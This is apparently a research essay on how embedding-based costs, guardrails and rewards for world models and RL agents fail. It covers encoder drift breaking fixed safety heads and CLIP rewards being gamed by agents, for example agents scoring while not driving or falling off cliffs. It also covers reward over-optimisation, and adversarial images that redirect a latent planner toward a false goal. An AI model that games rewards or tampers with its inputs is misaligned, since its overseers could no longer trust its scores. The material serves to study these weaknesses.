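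Changing the encoder slowly helps only the components that can adapt as it changes, and in LeCun's design the intrinsic cost is fixed. The critic can adapt, but its training targets come from the intrinsic cost, so it would learn any errors in that cost's output.

### A score that goes from 3 to −4

Suppose an encoder gives a scene the embedding (3, 4). A fixed linear head with weights (1, 0) gives it a score of 1·3 + 0·4 = 3. Further training then rotates the latent space by 90 degrees, which moves every point (x, y) to (−y, x). The scene's embedding is now (−4, 3), so the same weights give the same scene a score of −4.

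The training loss can't be used to detect a rotation of the latent space. If the encoder and predictor rotate together, every prediction error keeps its length, and an isotropic Gaussian is unchanged by rotation.

If the head is a guardrail that accepts positive scores, the robot now refuses a safe state. It can also accept a forbidden state. One at (−2, −5) used to score −2, but the turn takes it to (5, −2), where it scores 5 and passes. Slower learning only postpones these errors. If each update turns the space by one degree, the first lowers the safe state's score from 3 to 2.93, which nobody would notice, and the 37th makes it negative.

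Now suppose (3, 4) was the embedding of a goal photograph. If developers stored those two numbers, the retrained encoder maps the same scene to (−4, 3), at a squared distance of (−4 − 3)² + (3 − 4)² = 50 from the stored goal. If they stored the photograph and encode it again, the goal embedding is also (−4, 3), and the distance is 0. LeWM encodes the goal image whenever it plans, so a pure rotation does not change its cost.

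### Which objectives survive which changes

If retraining applies a matrix A to every embedding, the effect on each objective follows from simple algebra.

If retraining rotates every latent by Q, distances between freshly encoded images stay the same, because QᵀQ is the identity and so ‖Qu − Qv‖² = (u − v)ᵀQᵀQ(u − v) = ‖u − v‖². Cosines stay the same too. A fixed head with weights w fails because w·(Qz) = (Qᵀw)·z, so its output now depends on the old latent z along the direction Qᵀw instead of w.

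If retraining multiplies every embedding by the same factor, re-encoding the goal preserves the ranking of scenes by cost, but thresholds set on the old scale no longer work, as with the shrinking embeddings in the discussion of collapse. A goal vector stored before retraining specifies the wrong scene. If every embedding doubles, the goal scene moves from (3, 4) to (6, 8), and whatever used to be at (1.5, 2) moves to (3, 4) and has a cost of zero.

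Uneven stretching can also change how outcomes rank. Suppose the goal is (0, 0) and two outcomes are (2, 0) and (0, 3), with squared-distance costs of 4 and 9. If retraining halves the second coordinate, the costs become 4 and 2.25, and the planner picks the second outcome instead of the first.

When retraining removes a feature, encoding the goal again doesn't help. If the second number becomes zero for every scene, (3, 4) and (3, −4) both turn into (3, 0), and either outcome matches the new goal embedding perfectly. The stored vector is more useful here because every scene is at a squared distance of at least 16 from it, so developers can at least see from the cost, which never reaches zero, that something is wrong.

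| Objective | Rotation | Even rescaling | Uneven stretching | Loss of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a goal image encoded again | Unchanged | Same ranking, wrong thresholds | Ranking can change | Ignores the feature |
| Cosine with a goal encoded again | Unchanged | Unchanged | Ranking can change | Ignores the feature |
| Distance to a stored goal vector | Fails | Fails | Fails | Ignores the feature |
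| Fixed linear head | Fails | Same ranking, wrong thresholds | Ranking can change | Works if its weights ignored the feature |

Text goals do not always fit the second row. If developers retrain the image encoder but not the text encoder, the goal sentence's embedding does not change, so it behaves like a stored vector.

### When training can only rotate the embeddings

How much of this matters depends on which changes training really makes. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that under certain conditions only a rotation or a reflection is possible. In their model, the state of the world is a list z of N independent Gaussian numbers, and the next state is

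z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how similar successive states are. A camera turns each state into an image in some unknown, possibly very nonlinear way, and h(z) is the embedding of that image. Training minimises the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² while the embeddings form an exact isotropic Gaussian, as if SIGReg had fully succeeded. The lowest possible loss is 2(1 − ρ)N, and an encoder reaches it only if h(z) = Qz for some rotation or reflection Q.

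The proof splits each entry of the embedding into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order parts. Between consecutive states, these parts have correlations of ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on, or 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 when ρ = 0.9. The Gaussian constraint fixes the total variance, so any share that goes to a nonlinear part lowers the overall correlation and raises the loss.

Two successful training runs therefore produce Q₁z and Q₂z, and Q₂Q₁ᵀ, which is also a rotation or reflection, maps the first to the second.

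Klindt and colleagues also proved that a planner working on Qz finds the same plan, at the same cost, as one with access to z, provided that no rotation changes the cost function. Taken literally, this condition permits only costs that depend on the length of z, because a rotation can turn any vector into any other of the same length. Distance to a goal also qualifies if the goal rotates with everything else, which re-encoding the goal ensures. A cost head that treats one particular direction as pain or danger does not meet the condition. The theorem therefore appears to exclude the immutable cost proposed by LeCun, one of its co-authors.

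Klindt and colleagues proved that, among worlds whose variables are independent, statistically stable and subject to additive noise, this guarantee holds only for Gaussian ones. They then tested images of a two-jointed arm. When they sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian, a linear map recovered the angles from the embedding with an R² of up to 0.95. When they used recordings of an arm pursuing goals, a linear map from the angles to the embedding never had an R² above 0.5, and straight lines in latent space corresponded to indirect movements of the arm. The recordings broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one was responsible.

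Near misses are tolerable in principle. If the loss exceeds its minimum by δ and the covariance of the embeddings is off by ε, the squared distance from the best rotation is at most

D + (ε + D)², with D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

But successive video frames are very similar, and at ρ = 0.99 the formula multiplies δ by about 50.

The theorem also assumes that the embedding has exactly as many entries as the world has variables. In a test with eight variables and a smaller embedding, the encoder kept some variables almost intact and recorded the rest poorly. Klindt and colleagues do not establish which ones it keeps. Two training runs might therefore keep different variables, and no map between their embeddings could then restore the missing ones.

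### Encoders trained separately

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove a related theorem about JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data, such as photographs and captions. The two JEPAs learn the same embedding up to one rotation if their training pairs connect the same states of the world and the best solution is unique up to rotation. If the embeddings have k dimensions, k photographs with matching captions are then enough to find the rotation, as long as their embeddings are linearly independent. The theorem does not cover learned predictors, which LeWM and other world models have.

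Li (2026) objects in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that the uniqueness condition can be impossible to meet. If both members of every training pair show the same state, the prediction term is zero for any function of that state, so every function with the required mean and covariance is optimal, and two optimal encoders can differ as much as that constraint allows. With 60 states and embeddings of eight numbers, the optimal encoders form a family with 436 dimensions, of which rotations account for only 28.

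World models learn from successive frames, which usually show different states, so this extreme case doesn't apply to them. But the more alike the frames are, the less training penalizes a curved distortion, which is why Klindt and colleagues' bound loosens as ρ approaches 1.

Li also points out that paired samples fix only the relative orientation of two encoders, not their absolute orientation. The relative orientation is enough after retraining, because the old head already fits the old encoder. With too few pairs, part of the relative orientation remains undetermined. With 100 pairs and embeddings of 192 numbers, 92 directions can still rotate freely among themselves, in 92·91/2 = 4,186 independent ways.

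Two experiments from 2026 measured how separately trained encoders are related and got conflicting results. *Social-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained separate models on different views of the same surroundings, with no shared weights or data. It reports that a matrix W approximately converts one model's embeddings into the other's, z₂ ≈ Wz₁, even when the two views share hardly any pixels.

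They explain this with a symmetry of the prediction loss. If an encoder f and a predictor p make no errors, then for any invertible matrix A, the encoder Af and the predictor A·p(A⁻¹z) also make no errors, because the second predictor undoes A, forecasts as before and applies A again. This explains why two models may differ, but not why the difference should be linear, since the same argument holds for any invertible nonlinear function if the predictor is flexible enough. The near-linear relation is therefore an empirical finding. SIGReg narrows the possibilities a little, because rotations and reflections are the only matrices that leave an isotropic Gaussian unchanged.

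Once W is known, an old head can be reused without retraining by replacing its weights w with (W⁻¹)ᵀw. In the example, this turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and gives the scene at (−4, 3) its old score of 3. Zhang and colleagues name three cases in which the transfer can fail: W shrinks some direction almost to zero, W doesn't hold for new examples, or the task depends on features that W doesn't preserve.

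In *DuoJEPA*, Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker relation. They used the LeJEPA objective to train one encoder on optical satellite images and another on radar images of the same places. They then fitted a map between the two latent spaces on 8,000 pairs of images. To test the map, they converted the embedding of a new image and checked whether the matching image from the other set was among the ten nearest of 4,000 candidates, which would happen 0.25% of the time by chance.

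| Training and map | Optical to radar | Radar to optical |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training, rotation | 7.1% | 11.4% |
| Separate training, any linear map | 31.7% | 27.8% |
| Joint training, rotation | 70.4% | 69.5% |

In joint training, an extra network learned to translate each encoder's embeddings into the other's space, and its loss helped train both encoders. Gokmen and colleagues conclude that this training largely created the rotation rather than revealing an existing one.

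The low figures come from a single control run, which also used a different weight for SIGReg. Radar and optical sensors measure different physical quantities, so converting between them is harder than converting between two versions of one camera encoder. The training pairs were crops of a single image, and Balestriero and LeCun's theorem doesn't guarantee a shared rotation in that case. Even so, developers shouldn't assume that a rotation, or any linear map, connects two encoders trained from scratch. They would have to fit a map and test it on images that weren't used to fit it.

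### Drift in language models

Developers usually continue training from existing weights, which is a milder change than retraining from scratch. The clearest measurements of its effects come from language models. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) fitted probes to a model's internal activations and then trained the model further. Within 1,500 steps, the probes' accuracy was close to chance.

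Dingeto showed that the information was still there by running the same inputs through the old and new versions of the model and fitting an affine map (a matrix plus a constant shift) between the two sets of activations. The map restored the old probes to full performance in all nine cases, without any labels. A rotation alone corrected only about half of the drift. Correcting the rest required stretching or mixing along 16 to 64 directions. That kind of change can alter the ranking of distances even when developers encode the goal again.

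In the same study, a different training objective, which pulled the activations towards a lossy reconstruction of themselves, did destroy information. Even newly trained probes did worse afterwards. After an update, developers can therefore compare the old probe with a newly trained one. If only the old probe fails, the representation has drifted and realignment can help. If both fail, the feature is gone or has become too hard to read.

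Drift also affects scores that a system uses while it is learning. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added a small network to the reward model that trains a chatbot. The network adjusts the reward based on embeddings of the prompt and the response. When the embeddings came from a frozen copy of the language model, the variance of the network's output over 1,000 training steps was 0.002, and the finished chatbot's win rate on a standard comparison test was 90.8%. When they came from the model in training, the variance was 0.087 and the win rate was 87.1%.

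Chu also shows that if the network's output changes by at most L per unit of distance, drift can change a score by at most L times the distance the embedding has moved. This bound is zero for a frozen encoder. It can also be nearly exact: in the two-number example, L is 1, the embedding moved by √50 ≈ 7.07, and the score changed by 7.

### Freezing, realigning and encoding again

Freezing the encoder prevents drift completely, but as Maes and colleagues pointed out, the planner can then use only what the encoder already represents.

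Chu's arrangement avoids this restriction by using a frozen copy for the score while a second model keeps learning. It suits chatbots because the frozen copy can read the finished response. A planner scores forecasts, so a frozen encoder would also need its own predictor, and the robot would have to run two world models. The old world model still couldn't represent what only the new one had learned.

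A compromise is to let the encoder change but penalise large changes. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels from a weaker model and penalised the squared difference between their activations and those of a frozen copy. This method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. In one case, its lead over the weaker model on an unfamiliar dataset grew from 0.60 to 4.41 percentage points, but in another it stayed 2.61 points behind. They measured how well the reward models transferred to new data and did not test whether old heads still worked, but the penalty does discourage the rotation that would break them.

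Realignment does not constrain how the encoder is retrained. Developers run a saved set of images through the old and new encoders and fit an affine map between the two sets of embeddings. For LeWM the map has 192·192 + 192 = 37,056 numbers, so fitting it takes at least 193 images, and in practice many more, but no labels. Because the fit minimises average error, the map can be accurate overall and still misplace the direction that represents people if a person appears in only one image out of 1,000. The set should therefore contain far more hazards than ordinary footage does. It should also include forecasts, since Singh's learned head made larger errors on imagined embeddings than on real ones.

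*DSREG* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that could make realignment easier to check. After an unknown rotation, each entry of an embedding may mix several variables, such as the positions of a cup and a nearby knife. The method searches for the rotation in which each entry affects as few parts of the observation as possible. Zheng and colleagues prove that this isolates the individual variables, up to their order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same parts. Developers could then match the old and new entries one by one. They would still have to check the signs, because a guardrail with a flipped sign allows what it should block. The proof also assumes that the embeddings are a rotation of the true variables, and Klindt and colleagues did not find this with real recordings of the arm.

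For goal images, encoding them again is the remedy that takes the least computation, since it needs only one pass through the new encoder. This doesn't repair a trained head, but developers can keep the labelled images, embed them with the new encoder and retrain the head. Each update then requires a short training run and a new calibration of the threshold. Unlike an affine map, retraining also works after curved changes, provided the embedding still contains the feature. It is also a reasonable answer to Byrnes's question, though it gives up LeCun's requirement that the cost module never change, since the images and their human labels stay fixed but the head's weights change with every update.

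None of these methods stops an update from discarding the feature. To prevent this, Dingeto trained linear heads together with the language model, so that the training loss rose whenever the chosen content became harder to read. In a model with 160 million parameters and 64 target words, new probes then ranked a text containing a target word above one without it 95–99% of the time, up from 77–80%. In the best configuration, ordinary language modelling became only slightly worse. However, the heads' loss could fall even when the model had learned nothing. With 512 target words, the heads initially lowered their loss by predicting that every word was absent, and only a separately trained probe exposed the failure.

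## What happens when agents are trained on embedding-based rewards

Even a fixed encoder can produce a poor objective. The planners described so far compare a few thousand imagined futures before acting, whereas a reinforcement learning agent tries actions for millions of steps. Each update makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If the reward is too high in some situation the agent can reach, the agent has many chances to find that situation and learn to return to it.

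### CLIP similarity as a reward

CLIP can supply a reward without further training. Developers write a sentence describing the goal and embed it once. At each step, they render a frame of the simulation, embed it, and give the agent the cosine similarity between the two embeddings as its reward.

In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot this way on eight poses, each described in one short sentence. One author then watched 100 episodes per pose and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. The robot succeeded every time at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips successfully in 64% of episodes, and never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. The robot's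 round feet may make balancing on one leg impossible. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP doesn't distinguish hands on hips or crossed arms from ordinary standing.

How the robot was rendered strongly affected how often it knelt. With the simulator's original colours and camera, it knelt in 36% of episodes. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and adding a better camera angle raised it to 100%. CLIP's scores are less reliable on images that don't look like the photographs it learned from.

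The size of the encoder also affected whether the robot learned to kneel. It never did with any of the three smaller CLIP models and always did with the largest, although each result comes from only two training runs. Agreement between the reward and human labels improved smoothly with encoder size, so a test on labelled frames would not have shown at what size the robot would start to succeed.

### Goal-baseline regularisation

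A frame's embedding also reflects things that have nothing to do with the goal, such as the colour of the floor. To reduce their influence, Rocamonde and colleagues added a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". The reward becomes

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj_L(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

where s, g and b are the embeddings of the frame, the goal sentence and the baseline sentence, all scaled to length one. L is the line through b and g, proj_L(s) is the point on it nearest to s, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary cosine similarity.

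To see what it removes, let p be the frame's position along the line, with 0 at the baseline and 1 at the goal. The reward is then

R = 1 − ½ [ (1 − p)² · ‖g − b‖² + (1 − α)² · ‖s − proj_L(s)‖² ].

The second term measures all differences perpendicular to the line. Setting α to 0.5 cuts its weight to a quarter, and setting α to 1 removes it. Reducing the weight made the reward for kneeling agree better with human labels, especially for the smaller encoders. However, the success rates on the eight poses came from training without this change.

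With α = 1, the reward depends only on p. A robot kneeling on the floor and one kneeling on somebody's hand could have the same p, because neither sentence mentions people. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that the line may not capture everything relevant, and found that intermediate values of α usually worked best.

*Reward-Zero* (2026) also subtracts a baseline from CLIP's score. In a small test of whether the resulting score rises as a task progresses, it was right 72% of the time. Adding the score to a hand-written reward helped agents learn some simulated robot tasks faster. This use of CLIP is more modest because the hand-written reward still defines the task.

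### Competing descriptions and a threshold

According to *ReCAST* (2026), a study of training image generators, raw cosine similarities between CLIP's image and text embeddings fall in a narrow positive band because the two sets of embeddings occupy separate cones. The lowest CLIP score it recorded from any trained generator was 0.26. An agent rewarded with this similarity at every step therefore receives a fair amount of reward for almost any frame, and can get slightly more through changes unrelated to the task.

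Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, made the goal compete with other descriptions. For a frame o and a goal sentence l, they computed

p = exp(cos(o, l)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(o, l′)/τ)

where the sum runs over the goal and a fixed sample of other goals, and τ controls how sharply the formula favours the best match. The agent receives a reward of 1 if p exceeds a threshold β and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends as soon as it receives the 1.

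Suppose there are two descriptions, the goal and one alternative, τ is 0.01, and the frame's cosine similarities to them are 0.30 and 0.25. Then p is 0.993. If better lighting raises both similarities by 0.03, p doesn't change, so the agent gains nothing. It also gains nothing by pushing p higher or by staying in front of a frame that scores well. To exploit this reward, the agent has to fail in a way that looks much more like the goal than like any listed alternative.

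But p measures only how much better the frame matches the goal than the alternatives. Cosines of 0.15 and 0.10 also give 0.993, even though the frame matches neither sentence well. Baumli and colleagues drew their alternatives from goals they knew were achievable. In a warehouse, nobody could list everything that might go wrong, and an accident missing from the list might still be scored as a delivery.

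Baumli and colleagues tested an embedding-based reward in a simulated house, where agents had to find, lift and place objects, and on an emulated Android phone, where agents had to open apps. True success rose along with the reward, though it stayed somewhat lower. Encoders with up to 1.4 billion parameters gave more accurate rewards than those with 200 million, and the agents trained on them did better. They saw no case of true success falling while the reward kept rising, but they note that this holds only within their training budget.

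### Negation, order and spatial relations

The poses and the household goals all describe something visible in a single frame. Embedding similarity does much worse when a goal depends on what is absent, on the order of events, or on how objects are arranged.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) tested whether CLIP-type models could choose the right caption for an image from four options, some of which said that an object was absent. Most models did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption named objects that were present and 3% when it said that an object was absent. The embeddings of "a dog" and "no dog" are nearly the same. A robot rewarded for resemblance to "an aisle with no people" might therefore receive the highest reward in a crowded aisle.

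To test whether models recognize the order of events, Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues (2024), in *ViSTa Dataset*, matched more than 4,000 videos to step-by-step descriptions. CLIP accepts only still images, so they averaged the embeddings of 32 frames, which gives the same result whatever order the frames are in. A robot that services a machine and then switches it off would get the same score as one that safely switches it off first. ViCLIP, which takes video directly, also barely beat the baseline when only the order differed. GPT-4o, which answers in text, did better on short sequences, but its score fell by about half on videos with eight actions.

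CLIP also truncates long instructions, because it accepts at most 77 tokens. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), altering the captions of 22,000 images lowered the median similarity only from 0.303 to 0.294. In 43% of cases, the alteration came after the cut-off and did not affect the score. A safety condition that came after the cut-off in a long instruction would likewise have no effect on the reward.

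Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that some of these failures are geometric and that better training can't remove them. They show that if the embedding of a picture of two objects should match both objects' names and no others, the best choice is the sum of the two objects' embeddings, scaled to length one. The order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so if colours are added in the same way, a red cube beside a blue ball gets the same embedding as a blue cube beside a red ball. They extend the argument to spatial relations and negation.

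Despite the proof, an encoder could still keep the two scenes apart, because recognising objects requires only that the right name scores higher than the wrong ones, and many embeddings near the sum also satisfy that. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) found evidence that CLIP's space already has a direction associated with negation, and they used it to make CLIP respond to negated queries without retraining. Kang and colleagues' remedy keeps CLIP but replaces the single cosine similarity with a small network that scores a map of comparisons between every word and every image patch.

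### Agents that score well and fail

These tests examine encoders, and an agent might never reach the situations that an encoder misjudges. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore trained agents on three games in which the ordinary reward is rare, adding a reward for similarity between the agent's behaviour and written instructions. Although they had fine-tuned the encoders on expert play of the same games, the similarity stayed high when they negated the instruction, swapped the order of its parts or cut off half of the behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to fetch a key, agents earned reward for falling off cliffs.

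| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, thresholded | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Similarity, thresholded, with novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The scores come from one of the two similarity rewards tested, which uses single frames. Agents trained with it performed worse than agents given no added reward. In a separate experiment with artificial errors, rewarding wrong states did more damage than failing to reward right ones.

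Huang and colleagues' thresholded version gives a reward once per instruction, and a smaller one if the agent's recent behaviour has often passed the threshold. This helped in two of the games. But combining it with the novelty bonus clearly beat the novelty bonus alone only in Montezuma's Revenge, and in Crafter every agent with a similarity reward did worse than one without. Huang and colleagues set the threshold so that a chosen share of successes would pass it, which limits how many successes the reward misses but not how many failures pass.

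In *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Adeniji, Xie and colleagues chose not to use embedding-based scores as the task reward because the scores fluctuated even during expert demonstrations. They used the scores only in a first stage of training, to steer a robot towards handling objects, and gave novelty nine times as much weight. They then trained the robot on the actual task with a scripted reward.

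The most detailed recent measurements come from Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*. They gave simulated cars a bonus for frames that CLIP scored as similar to descriptions of good driving. A second CLIP score, for similarity to sentences such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier", was meant to make the agent more cautious. On a racetrack, none of the scores rose in the 40 steps before a collision. Even the score for the crash sentences was lower on average before contact than at other times.

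With the CLIP bonus, the share of episodes with very heavy collision costs fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in dense traffic on a large map, but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in light traffic on a small map. Part of the improvement in dense traffic may come from cars that hardly drove. There, 28.6% of episodes with the bonus had no collisions and very little reward for driving, compared with 5.2% without it.

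On the racetrack, one group of agents logged an average reward of 31.8 late in training, but earned only 0.06 once Tetteh and Fleming removed the bonus. No car completed even the first of the track's seven stages, though a developer who watched only the logged reward would have thought the agents were learning to drive. The narrow band of cosines accounts for most of the difference between the two rewards. Tetteh and Fleming rescaled each cosine to lie between 0 and 1, so 0.25 became 0.625. At a weight of 0.1, that adds 62.5 to the reward over an episode of 1,000 steps, whether or not the car moves. An extra factor reduced the bonus when the gap between CLIP's scores for good and bad driving was near its median for a car taking random actions.

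Rewards based on a model's generated answers can fail in the same way. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (*From Demonstrations to Rewards*, June 2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a task called Assemble-Nut. The reward was a vision-language model's answer, based on video, about whether the robot had succeeded. The model often classified an attempt as successful when the arm had only picked up the nut. The reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task. On the same benchmark, agents trained with RoboCLIP, an embedding-based reward, solved none of the tasks.

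Gumbsch and colleagues then had a second model rewrite the task instruction, using three demonstrations to check each version. On a task of moving a can, false reports of success in the demonstration clips fell from 26.1% to zero, although the first model now missed 31.2% of real successes. Agents trained on the new answers did much better. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that false positives do more harm than false negatives.

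In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues used rewards that came mostly from fixed rules. They trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, with a reward that checked only the form of the answer and favoured refusals. After training, 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter model's answers exploited the reward, compared with 18.3% of the 32-billion-parameter model's, but 54.9% of the larger model's answers were still worse than before training. They varied the size of the model being trained but not of anything that computed the reward, so the result doesn't show what effect a larger encoder would have.

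### Reward heads on language models

The reward models that train chatbots are a more widely used kind of embedding-based reward. Developers usually take a language model and replace its output layer with a linear head,

r = w · h + b,

where h is the hidden state at the last token, in effect an embedding of the prompt and the response. They train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, so that the preferred response gets the higher score. The training normally adjusts the whole network as well as w. Human judgements have therefore shaped the representation, as the third view of latent costs recommends.

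These rewards fail under pressure too. The standard demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller ones to imitate its judgements, and optimised responses against the small ones. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. This is called over-optimisation. When the method was to generate n responses and keep the best, the true gain followed

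R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected responses have moved from the original ones. (This α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the settings above.) The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the second term became β · log d, which also produces a peak.

Larger reward models had a smaller β. Halving β doubles the distance d to the peak, and because d grows slowly with n, the number of responses needed to reach the peak grows much more. For example, a peak at 20 responses would move to about 9,700. There is still a peak as long as β is above zero.

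This is unsurprising with a linear head, because w · h keeps growing as h moves in the direction of w, whereas the distance to a goal embedding is smallest at the goal. Most language models normalise their hidden states, which gives w · h a maximum, but the hidden state that reaches it may be far from those of any response the raters saw.

Later work tries to keep the hidden states similar to familiar ones. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) kept the original output layer alongside the reward head and trained both, so that h had to remain useful for generating text. This improved accuracy on unfamiliar data and reduced over-optimisation. The frozen copy in Chu's experiments and Le and colleagues' penalty on changed activations use a similar idea.

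*InfoRM* (2024), by Miao, Zhang and colleagues, instead inspects the hidden states, passing them through a bottleneck meant to keep only what predicts human preference. Over-optimised responses tended to be outliers there, so developers could treat a rise in outliers as a signal to stop training. An exploit that looks like an ordinary good response would not be an outlier. If h is the same for an honest answer and a convincing false one, neither the head nor the monitor can separate them.

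### Whether larger encoders close the gap

Larger encoders help with goals that a single picture can show, as both Rocamonde and colleagues and Baumli and colleagues found with trained agents. Alhamoud and colleagues saw no improvement on negation between CLIP models with 86 million and 632 million parameters, but fine-tuning on millions of negated captions raised recall on negated queries by 10%. Averaging a video's frames discards the order of events, and a larger encoder cannot recover it.

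For the goals where a larger model helps, it is unclear whether it removes the exploits or makes them harder to find. Rocamonde and colleagues left robustness under optimisation pressure to future work, and Baumli and colleagues' agents may have stopped training before they found any exploits. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a larger model only delays finding them, but their reward models scored text.

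Training agents far past the usual stopping point could show whether larger encoders prevent an eventual drop in true success or only delay it. Researchers would take several CLIP models that differ only in size, use each to reward agents in a simulator that can check true success, and continue every run for perhaps 100 times the normal training length. If larger encoders only delay the drop, success will peak and then fall with every model, but later with the larger ones. If they prevent it, success with the larger models will level off and stay there.

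An ordinary training run can miss an exploit by chance, so some agents should start in failure states that already score highly. If an agent stays in one, it has exposed a flaw in the reward that a longer run might have found anyway. Some tasks should depend on objects being absent or arranged in a certain way, and one of the smaller encoders should get extra training on captions that describe absence and arrangement. If agents trained with that encoder go longer before exploiting the reward than agents trained with the largest ordinary encoder, then the captions matter more than the number of parameters.

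## Whether an input can match the goal embedding without the goal being met

The agents that exploited CLIP scores did so in ordinary scenes that the encoder scored too highly. An input can also match a goal embedding almost exactly without showing the goal scene, although a goal embedding looks like a harder target because the cost reaches zero only for an exact match. An outside attacker can alter an image before it reaches the encoder, an agent can change what its own camera sees, and a planner can choose actions whose predicted outcome matches the goal embedding but whose real outcome does not. Experiments have demonstrated the false matches that attackers and planners produce, but those from agents tampering with their own view have so far only been argued for.

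### Why many images share an embedding

LeWM's encoder reduces an image's 150,528 colour values to 192 numbers. If each value in a photograph can change by up to 4 of its 255 levels, which people hardly notice, it has nine possible settings, and the photograph has 9^150,528 versions, or about 2^477,000. At 32 bits per number, there are at most 2^6,144 different embeddings, so an enormous number of versions must share exactly the same one.

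Small changes to a photograph of a messy table are a problem if they can move its embedding far away, to that of a cleared table. Suppose one entry of the embedding were a sum of the photograph's colour values, each with a weight of +1 or −1. Changing every value by 4 levels in whichever direction raises the sum would raise it by about 602,000. Random changes of up to 8 levels would mostly cancel out and typically move it by only about 1,900. Real encoders aren't linear, but a carefully chosen change can still have a large effect where stronger noise has almost none.

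*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) argues that networks are too sensitive to changes that mean nothing and too insensitive to changes that matter. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises 2023 experiments on this insensitivity, in which Feather and colleagues built images to match a photograph's activations at a chosen layer of a vision network. Images matched at a deep layer looked like noise, and people sorting them into 16 categories did little better than chance.

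### Matching one photograph to another

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that an image whose representation closely matches another's can also look like an ordinary picture of something else. They mainly studied Caffenet, a classifier that represents an image by 4,096 numbers in one of its last layers. They slightly altered a source photograph so that its representation approached that of an unrelated guide photograph.

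Changing each colour value by at most 10 levels cut the distance to the guide's representation to about 12% of its original value. The altered image showed no visible trace of the guide. In a test with 100 pairs, the classifier gave the altered image the guide's label 95% of the time and never the source's. The new representations were also not outliers. In 71% of cases, the altered image had exactly the same three nearest neighbours as its guide, so a monitor for unusual embeddings would have little to detect.

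Sabour and colleagues got similar results from a network with random orthogonal weights, which suggests that the weakness comes partly from the structure of deep networks and not only from their training. When they replaced the trained network with a linear approximation, the distance never fell below 80% of its original value, so the simple sum above can't be the whole explanation. The method didn't always work on low-resolution images or hand-drawn characters.

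### Altered images in LeWorldModel

A false match that would produce a wrong label in a classifier can change what the robot tries to achieve in a latent planner. Bhosikar and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with LeWM's public weights. They altered Push-T images so that each embedding approached that of a scene with the block in a different pose. They checked the result with a probe that was trained to read positions from unaltered images and was not used to choose the changes. They counted an alteration as successful if the probe's estimate of the block's pose was closer to the false pose than to the true one.

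With changes of at most 4/255, this happened in 95% of scenes for a shift of 9 pixels, 81% for a rotation of 45 degrees and 73% for a shift of 17 pixels. A shift of 35 pixels worked in only 24% of scenes, but doubling the permitted change raised that to 90%. For the moderate shifts, the probe's estimate of the agent's position changed by only a few pixels. Such selective changes are possible because moving the block and moving the agent change the embedding in nearly perpendicular directions within any one scene.

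The planner then received an altered goal image, with everything else unchanged. In Push-T, with a false goal 17 pixels from the true one, success fell from 87.0% to 32.3%. With random noise of up to 8/255, success was 87.7%. Altering the camera images instead of the goal image reduced success to 35.3%. When the goal image had changes of up to 8/255, the block finished closer to the false goal than to the true one in 65% of episodes, which shows that the planner was pursuing the wrong goal rather than acting at random.

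The attack on the goal image also worked in LeWM's other three environments. The table gives success rates over 300 episodes for Push-T and 250 for each of the others.

| Environment | True goal image | Altered, up to 4/255 | Altered, up to 8/255 | Ordinary image of the false goal | Noise, up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
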